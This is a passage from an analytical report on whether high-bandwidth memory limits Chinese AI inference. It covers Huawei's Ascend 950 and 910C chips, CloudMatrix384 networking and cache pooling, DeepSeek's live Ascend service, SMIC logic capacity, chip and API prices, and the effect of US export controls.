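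### What pooling costs

The decode chips exchange far more data with each other than they receive from prefill. In each layer, a die sends a token to eight experts in messages of 7.5 kilobytes and gets back results of 14 kilobytes each:

8 × (7.5 + 14) = 172 kilobytes per layer, or about 10 megabytes per token over roughly 60 layers.

An answer of 256 tokens therefore generates about 2.6 GB of traffic, nine times the 288 MB cache that arrived from prefill. With 256 dies, Zuo and colleagues measured 152 microseconds to send the tokens out and 149 to collect the results. Over 60 layers, these exchanges would add 18 milliseconds to each step if the chips did nothing else while waiting. To reduce the delay, they split the batch in two and computed on one half while the other was in transit, which raised decode output by 6% to 9%. The gain is small partly because Huawei's network is already fast;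 the H800 took 194 and 360 microseconds for the same two exchanges.

The network needs a lot of power. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory capacity but draws 4.1 times the power, or 1.9 times as much per unit of bandwidth. They considered this tolerable in China, where generating capacity has been growing quickly and chips are scarcer than electricity.

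Reliability may be a harder problem. CloudMatrix384 needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for each accelerator, to convert electrical signals to light and back. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a year, more than one would fail each week on average. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 and then dropped it because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

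Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Each chip can send data into the network at a published rate of 1 TB/s, but distant chips may receive it more slowly. Software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes the 950's dedicated communication engine, which handles exchanges between chips without taking up the cores that do the calculations.

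### Moving idle caches to ordinary memory

A session's cache is idle while a user reads an answer or an agent waits for a program to finish, so the operator can move it out of HBM and bring it back later. CloudMatrix384 moves idle caches to its CPUs' DRAM, which all the accelerators can read over the network.

The system divides each cache into blocks of 128 to 512 tokens and labels each block with a code calculated from its text and the text before it. Requests that open with the same instructions get the same codes for those instructions, so they can share one stored copy. When a new request arrives, the prefill machine looks up the codes, loads the blocks that already exist and calculates only the rest. If the DRAM fills up, the system moves the least recently used blocks to flash drives.

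Zuo and colleagues tested this with 4,096-token prompts. When the cache for half of each prompt was already stored, the first token of the answer arrived 34% sooner than with no stored cache. At 90%, it arrived 59% sooner and prefill throughput rose 2.28-fold. Throughput would have risen tenfold if it depended only on the number of tokens left to calculate, so loading the blocks and other overheads must take up much of the possible gain. Reading the blocks over Unified Bus gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of the ordinary data-centre network.

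The same pool can hold whole models. In a test with eight models, Zuo and colleagues could load any of them from shared DRAM in about five seconds. When each server relied on its own DRAM, it usually lacked the model it needed, and switching took 281 seconds on average. So an operator can keep rarely used models out of HBM until someone requests them.

None of this works for a cache in active use, because decode reads the whole cache for each new token. A 950DT can read the example model's 10.7 GB cache from HBM in 2.7 milliseconds. Reading it from the server's own DRAM would take 42 milliseconds over a direct connection at 256 GB/s, the speed Zuo and colleagues give for such links, and reading it from another server at 25 GB/s would take 430 milliseconds. Sparse attention might allow most of the cache to stay in DRAM, with only the selected tokens in HBM, but the chip would then have to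 fetch different tokens at every step.

Stored caches are also useless for prompts that share no opening with earlier ones. Reasoning models further limit reuse because they usually drop their intermediate reasoning before the next turn. The final answer then moves to an earlier position in the text, and its cached keys, which depend on position, no longer match. Zuo and colleagues therefore normally do not store what R1 produces in decode, so the model has to process the answer again as part of the next turn's prompt.

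### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

A more drastic approach is to hold a model's weights in memory on the logic die instead of in separate memory stacks, as accelerators from the American companies Groq and Cerebras do. On-die memory is much faster than HBM but holds far less.

A conventional chip's on-chip cache is far too small to hold a large model. R1's weights would fill the caches of more than 5,200 Ascend 950s, and each conversation of 32,768 tokens would need another 18. Chips built for the purpose would devote more of their area to memory, so fewer would be needed, but each would have less room for arithmetic. *SPAD* rejects the idea because of its cost. At that cost, it makes most sense for small models or for customers who will pay a lot for very fast answers. In China, it would remove the need for memory stacks but require a much larger number of advanced logic dies.

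### DeepSeek's live service on Ascend chips

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over a two-hour period, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second.

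The chips were 950DTs rather than 950PRs, which have slower memory, so the figures don't disprove the claim that slower memory is unsuitable for large-scale inference. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site, and *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026), which is based on DeepSeek's own announcement, both name a machine type built on the 950DT, and neither mentions the 950PR. The figures cover both stages of inference, so DeepSeek was evidently using HBM for prefill as well as decode.

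DeepSeek's workload may explain why it did not reserve its 950DTs for decode. According to 凤凰网, 97.2% of input tokens were already cached, compared with 56.3% in the figures DeepSeek published for its earlier service on H800s. An average prompt had only about 2,800 tokens left to process. At the reported 26,030 new tokens a second per chip, prefill took about a tenth of a second of one chip's time per prompt, so a separate group of prefill chips would have saved little HBM.

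V4.1-Flash's small cache makes this reuse practical. Each chip processed 929,600 input tokens a second, including tokens from stored caches. At 890 bytes per token, it had to load only about 0.8 GB of stored cache a second. DeepSeek-V3's cache would have required 64 GB a second for the same traffic, more than twice the typical data transfer speed between servers.

The service also appears to be profitable. DeepSeek calculates that each chip earns about 118 yuan ($17.50) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT would earn back its price, which Epoch AI assumes is $20,000, in about seven weeks, not counting the cost of electricity and the rest of the machine.

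DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascends. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that most of its tokens still came from Western hardware. The new software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests that DeepSeek has not given them up. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's official API since it released V4 in April 2026. They analysed V4-Flash running on the 950DT. Huawei had scheduled that chip for the fourth quarter, so the early traffic may have run on other Ascends.

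The claim that slower memory is unsuitable is therefore too broad for prefill, which needs little bandwidth according to measurements on the 910C. DeepSeek's service provides no evidence either way for decode. Even for decode, "unsuitable" is probably too strong. A 950PR has 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth, so memory-bound work would need about two and a half times as many chips.

Slower memory might be acceptable for V4.1-Flash. Its main network takes up about 276 GB at half a byte per weight, or 4.3 GB per chip when spread over 64 950PRs. Each chip could read its share in 2.7 milliseconds. DeepSeek's users receive a token about every 7.2 milliseconds, so the slower memory alone would not prevent the 950PRs from matching that speed. However, communication between the chips and reading the caches would use up some of the remaining time, and the operator would have to buy many more logic dies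 for the same total output. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company intends to rely on LPDDR instead of HBM in later accelerators, though Epoch thinks a severe enough shortage could change that.

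## Whether memory is the binding limit on Chinese inference

The sixth premise is that no other input runs out before HBM does. Huawei also needs logic dies and packaging capacity, and the operators who buy its accelerators need electricity and good software. More HBM would let Chinese models generate more text only if there were enough of these other inputs too.

### How to recognise a binding limit

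Each Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If the packaging plant ruins none of them:

number of 910Cs = the lesser of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8).

Each 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of HBM. With 2 million dies and 4 million stacks, Huawei can make 500,000 910Cs and has a million dies left over. It can't use those dies without more HBM, so HBM is the binding limit until Huawei has 8 million stacks, enough for all 2 million dies.

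Outsiders cannot count Huawei's processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, but they can look for indirect evidence. If HBM is the binding limit, other inputs will usually go unused, buyers will bid up the price of HBM, and designers will find ways to use less of it. The Ascend 950PR looks like a design that uses less HBM, if its memory is something close to LPDDR.

The 950PR also complicates the definition because it uses the same compute dies as the 950DT. When HBM runs out, Huawei can still use leftover dies to make 950PRs, each with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so more dies raise total bandwidth even when HBM is short. HBM can therefore be the binding limit on accelerators suited to decode but not on accelerators in general.

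### New accelerators and the whole fleet

Most claims about the HBM shortage concern how many accelerators China can make in a year, but Chinese companies run inference on all the hardware available to them, including older Ascends, Nvidia chips and computers rented abroad.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. If all of them except the 653,000 910Cs were 910Bs, each with four 400 GB/s memory stacks, the chips have a combined memory bandwidth of about 3.1 million TB/s. That is about 80% of the bandwidth Huawei would add in 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its output. A year without new HBM would stop this fleet from growing, but the existing chips would keep producing text.

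Capacity abroad has been less secure since the US licensing rule of November 2026. The Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报 reports in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) that services already running have a 90-day transition. If that period started when the rule took effect, it ends in mid-February 2027. Chinese companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips will presumably want more domestic ones, which would make the supply of new HBM matter more.

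### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI adds up the memory available from each source to estimate how many accelerators Huawei can make in 2026. Its median estimate is 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei itself expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. The next table multiplies each part of that output by its chip's bandwidth.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | Total bandwidth, million TB/s | Share |
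|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR or similar, from China | 750,000 | 1.20 | 31% |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 1.38 | 36% |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.32 | 8% |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 3.86 | 100% |

Chips without HBM make up half of the units and nearly a third of the bandwidth. Foreign HBM supplies 44% of the bandwidth, and Chinese HBM supplies only a quarter. The stockpile will not be available in 2027, so Huawei has to replace more than a third of the bandwidth to keep the total from falling.

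The 950DT rows are the most doubtful because, according to Downing, Chinese makers had still not reached volume production of HBM in late November. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM in 2026, the total would fall to 2.9 million TB/s, and 950PRs would provide 41% of it.

The same figures give a rough test of whether HBM is the binding limit. Suppose Huawei received another million stacks fast enough for the 950DT. At an 80% packaging yield, that would be enough for 200,000 950DTs. If Huawei had spare dies for them, total bandwidth would rise by 21%. If it had to take the dies from 950PRs, bandwidth would rise by 12%. Enough dies for 200,000 more 950PRs, with no more HBM, would raise bandwidth by 8%, provided that Huawei could also get the ordinary memory. More HBM would therefore raise bandwidth the most, but more dies would also raise it.

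### A ceiling on tokens per second

Dividing the fleet's bandwidth by the data a chip must read for each token gives the most text it could generate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a suitable model for this, with 1.6 trillion weights, of which each token uses 49 billion, according to Doubleword, a company that sells access to it. At one byte per weight, and with each request served separately:

3.86 million TB/s ÷ 49 GB ≈ 79 million tokens a second.

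No operator would serve the model that way. In a batch of 4,000, the chips read nearly all 1.6 TB of weights at each step, but the requests share the reading, which comes to 0.4 GB per token. If each request also has 100,000 tokens of context, at about 5 kilobytes per token, its KV cache adds up to 0.5 GB:

3.86 million TB/s ÷ 0.9 GB ≈ 4.3 billion tokens a second.

That is about three tokens a second for every person in China. Each token needs about 98 billion calculations, excluding attention, and the 1.5 million chips can together do about 1.7 million PFLOPS in 8-bit formats, enough for 17.5 billion tokens a second. At this batch size and context length, the new chips therefore run out of bandwidth well before computing power. Sparse attention narrows the gap.

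Actual throughput would be much lower. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, 910Cs generated 607 tokens a second for each TB/s of bandwidth when running DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model, with contexts of about 4,000 tokens. At that rate, the whole 2026 output would generate 2.3 billion tokens a second.

Even this figure assumes that every chip spends all its time on decode. Operators also use accelerators for prefill and training, and many sit idle at night, when fewer people send requests. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, and excluding it lowers both batched figures by 31%. The calculation also counts chips that leave the factory in December as if they had worked all year. However, it omits speculative decoding, older chips and chips made by Huawei's competitors, all of which would raise the figure.

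### The gap with Nvidia

Counting memory from all sources, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch then estimates how far behind Huawei would be with only Chinese HBM, and splits the gap into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. Usable HBM is what remains after losses in making and packaging the stacks.

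| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Each total is the product of the two factors that go into it. In 2026, for instance, 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197.

The gap is much smaller in bandwidth than in compute because Nvidia's main technical advantage is in logic. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors on a square millimetre as SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, but denser logic doesn't make a memory stack faster. Huawei's 96 GB 950DT has 42 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte of memory, while Nvidia's B300 has 28. Bandwidth has also improved more slowly than compute across the industry, so a company three or four years behind has a smaller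 bandwidth gap to close.

Memory bandwidth is the fairer measure for decode, though it ignores how many KV caches a chip can hold. By bandwidth, Huawei's expected 2026 output from all sources is equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s. That would be 5% to 6% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s based on Epoch AI's figures.

The 2028 column depends heavily on one product, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 GB of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB because Nvidia is also short of HBM and may cut the amount on each chip. Less memory per chip would raise Nvidia's compute per gigabyte and make Huawei look worse on that row, even if Huawei's supply did not change.

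### Logic dies from SMIC

Patel and colleagues made the clearest case that logic is plentiful. In September 2025, they estimated that Huawei could have shipped 1.175 million Ascends that year, instead of 805,000, with enough HBM for all its dies. For 2026, they estimated that it could ship over 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, but 300,000 with the HBM they expected. They also noted that Beijing's request for relief from the HBM controls left out lithography tools and access to TSMC. This is good evidence of what Chinese officials thought was scarcest, although governments also ask for what they think they can get.

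Making 5 million 910Cs would take nearly all of SMIC's advanced production. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 of the 910C's dies, at some 665 square millimetres each. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 at the end of 2026. At the midpoint of that range, SMIC could print about 50 million such dies in 2026. If one in five worked, SMIC would have the 10 million dies needed for 5 million 910Cs, but almost no capacity left for phone chips or other companies' AI chips.

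A yield of one working die in five is realistic, since Tom's Hardware reports that about four out of five dies fail for Cambricon, a Chinese designer that competes with Huawei for the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. A contributor's column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026), puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%.

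These figures are enough to check whether Huawei has the logic for 1.5 million accelerators:

1. The two 950s need 1.07 million × 2 = 2.14 million good dies, or 2.7 million at an 80% packaging yield. Each die covers about 400 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 140.
2. At a 20% yield, that takes about 8,000 wafers a month.
3. The 430,000 910Cs take another 5,600, or fewer if Huawei still has dies that it bought from TSMC.
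4. The total is 13,600 wafers a month. Huawei's 43% share comes to about 22,600.

The supply of logic dies is therefore sufficient, but the margin is much smaller than the gap between 5 million and 300,000. Huawei would run short if the yield fell below about 12%, or if it used half its wafers for phone chips. The yield could also be better than 20%. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70% of small phone dies working would leave about 35% of the 950's dies working. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's to raise the yield.

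Outside engineers disagree about SMIC's newest process, N+3, which Epoch AI says Huawei uses for the 950. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) examined a phone chip made with N+3 and judged the process unsuitable for data-centre chips because the yield on such large dies would be too low. But Epoch AI says Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR by then, so N+3 can evidently make these dies, whatever the cost.

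*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and was raising prices. This fits a shortage of logic chips better than a surplus, but the figure covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make simpler chips. SMIC would also be busy if HBM were the limit, because it could make phone chips on the wafers Huawei did not need.

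The November 2026 rule may tighten the supply of logic chips. Patel and colleagues had argued that SMIC could give more capacity to AI chips because Chinese phone companies could have their chips made by TSMC. According to 经济观察报, Chinese designers could previously order chips of 16 nanometres and below from foreign factories if the factory or packaging plant certified that they had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Under the rule, new designs now need a licence or an official ruling that they are not controlled. TSMC has reportedly paused orders from affected customers. If those customers turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei and Cambricon for its wafers.

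### Packaging, software and power

TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced logic, HBM and AI chip packaging among the technologies to which China's access is "severely constrained", but does not rank them. Epoch AI assumes that HBM runs out first and acknowledges that its figures are upper limits if packaging or logic runs out first. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 90% would give Huawei an eighth more accelerators from the same memory.

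Better software would raise output without any additional hardware, so strictly speaking, HBM is never the only limit. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's programming software, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent its own engineers and still could not complete a training run. Inference is easier, as DeepSeek's live service on the 950DT shows, and Epoch AI expects such use to expose problems that Huawei can fix. Better software also produces more output from each stack of HBM, which makes additional memory more valuable.

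Electricity is the least likely limit. If each accelerator, with its share of the servers and network, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 1.5 million accelerators would draw 2.25 gigawatts, or about 20 terawatt-hours in a year of continuous use. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year. Individual sites may still have to wait for a grid connection, but the national supply could support many times that number of chips.

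### Accelerator prices

In September 2026, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported large increases, citing people familiar with the matter.

| Accelerator card | Earlier price, yuan | September 2026, yuan | Yuan per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 167,000–208,000 in July (calculated) | over 250,000 | 63 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 in January | over 80,000 | 50 |
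| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 in January | over 110,000 | 34 |

Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip, the 690, by 20% to 30% in two months, and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar increases. Sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies buy on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere. Cambricon told a newspaper that it had announced no price increase and asked investors to rely on its official statements, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026).

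The pattern only partly supports the HBM explanation. The 950PR probably has no HBM, yet its price rose by a third, more than the price of the 910C, which has eight stacks. Something besides the cost of HBM pushed up the 950PR's price, possibly the higher price of ordinary DRAM or demand from customers who cannot get a 950DT.

The price difference between the two 950s is more informative, because they use the same processor. A 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,300) more than a 950PR. That is about $6,300 for each of its four memory stacks, more than the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted for smuggled HBM3E. Some of the difference is surely profit, and the 950DT's price is a quote rather than a recorded sale price. Still, customers seem willing to pay about three times as much for the same processor with faster memory, as one would expect if HBM were the scarce part.

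At the September price of 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, the 950DT offers a little over half as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI had found the two equal by assuming a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. The higher price also means DeepSeek would take about three months, instead of seven weeks, to earn back the price of each chip, before the cost of power and servers. That is still very short for such equipment. An operator with those returns would buy many more chips if it could get them, so supply rather than demand seems to be limiting DeepSeek's service.

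Suppliers are rationing chips as well as raising prices. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that no 910Cs were left to buy. According to Reuters, Iluvatar CoreX doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, including some it had intended to use itself. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

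### What model providers charge

DeepSeek has linked its prices to the supply of Huawei's Ascend chips. When it released V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei was supplying many Ascend 950 systems. Fortune (2026) reported that other Chinese developers were also raising prices and had stopped selling subscriptions with unlimited use.

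V4-Pro's price then fell much sooner than the supply of 950DTs could explain:

| Date in 2026 | V4-Pro, price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| April, at release | $3.48 |
| May, after a permanent 75% cut | $0.87 |
| June, peak rate announced | $1.77 |
| From August 16 | $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 at other times |

DeepSeek's May price cut does not fit easily with the view that a shortage of chips determines what Chinese companies charge. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, the cut went against the trend, as some cloud providers, including Chinese ones, raised prices by as much as 463%. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, describes the cut as the start of a price war. DeepSeek may simply have sold capacity cheaply to win customers.

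The low price lasted less than three months. DeepSeek (2026) said the August rates would make scheduling more flexible, and Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, quotes its aim "to allocate resources more reasonably". A company has reason to charge double at busy times if it has more requests than it can handle then and spare capacity at other hours. The pricing is therefore evidence that DeepSeek was short of accelerators at peak times, but it does not show which component was scarce. Even the off-peak price more than doubled, so DeepSeek may also have wanted higher profits ahead of a planned stock market listing.

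### What the controls achieved

Patel and colleagues consider the HBM controls a success. They argue that without the controls, Huawei would have served Chinese models on Ascend chips at scale, and DeepSeek's V4 would have appeared months earlier. They predicted that Huawei would make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle HBM.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Huawei nearly doubled its output instead. The prediction about Chinese HBM held up much better than the one about accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to supply at most 300,000 910Cs, which would have a total bandwidth of 0.96 million TB/s. The 240,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate have the same total bandwidth. The rest of Huawei's output came mainly from a chip designed to work without HBM, and partly from leftover and smuggled HBM.

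The comparison with unlimited HBM also overstates what the controls prevented. Five million 910Cs would need at least 40 million stacks, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 contain about 47 million, if each has eight. Huawei could hardly have bought nearly as much as Nvidia in a worldwide shortage, even with older and smaller stacks. Yicai Global reported in May that HBM prices had risen more than sixfold in six months, and 观察者网 cites Micron's expectation that memory will stay scarce beyond 2027. Without the controls, China would still have had to compete for HBM, but it could have bought at the world price and added to its 13 million stacks rather than having only those to draw on.

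Chinese commentators often argue that the controls have mainly strengthened China's own industry. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites observers who consider the move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. SMIC's profit rose 123% in a year, and Chinese customers provided 91% of its revenue. The argument is fairly convincing for logic chips, because customers who cannot use TSMC have to pay for SMIC's expansion.

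The evidence on HBM is more mixed. The controls clearly brought forward domestic production, as CXMT decided to start despite poor yields. But the same rules restrict the tools it needs to improve those yields, and it has had little reason to hurry because ordinary DRAM is profitable. The two claims are also compatible, since controls can deprive China of cheap memory for several years and still leave it with a stronger memory industry.

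The number of years depends partly on when HBM stops being the limit. Epoch AI expects the main reason Huawei trails Nvidia to shift towards chip performance by 2028, but Huawei could still be short of HBM then. In Epoch AI's model, smuggling in ten times as much HBM as the domestic supply would raise Huawei's 2028 output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Output that rises in proportion to HBM indicates that HBM is the binding limit, but the model assumes this relationship.

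The shift also looks smaller when measured by bandwidth. The factors in the gap multiply, so their contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the HBM shortage accounts for 81% of the compute gap in 2026 and 52% in 2028, but for all of the bandwidth gap in 2026 and 69% in 2028. A company that mainly wants to run decode would therefore still gain more from a larger supply of HBM than from matching Nvidia's bandwidth per gigabyte.

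HBM would stop being the binding limit only if Huawei ran out of logic dies or packaging first. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to provide as much bandwidth in 2028 as 2.8 million H100s, enough for about 980,000 Ascend 960s at 9.6 TB/s each. If each 960 needs twice as much silicon as a 950, making them at a 20% yield would take about 14,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 a month by the end of 2027. Logic would become the limit sooner if Huawei paired more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, as Nvidia does, or if CXMT raised its yields much faster than SMIC.
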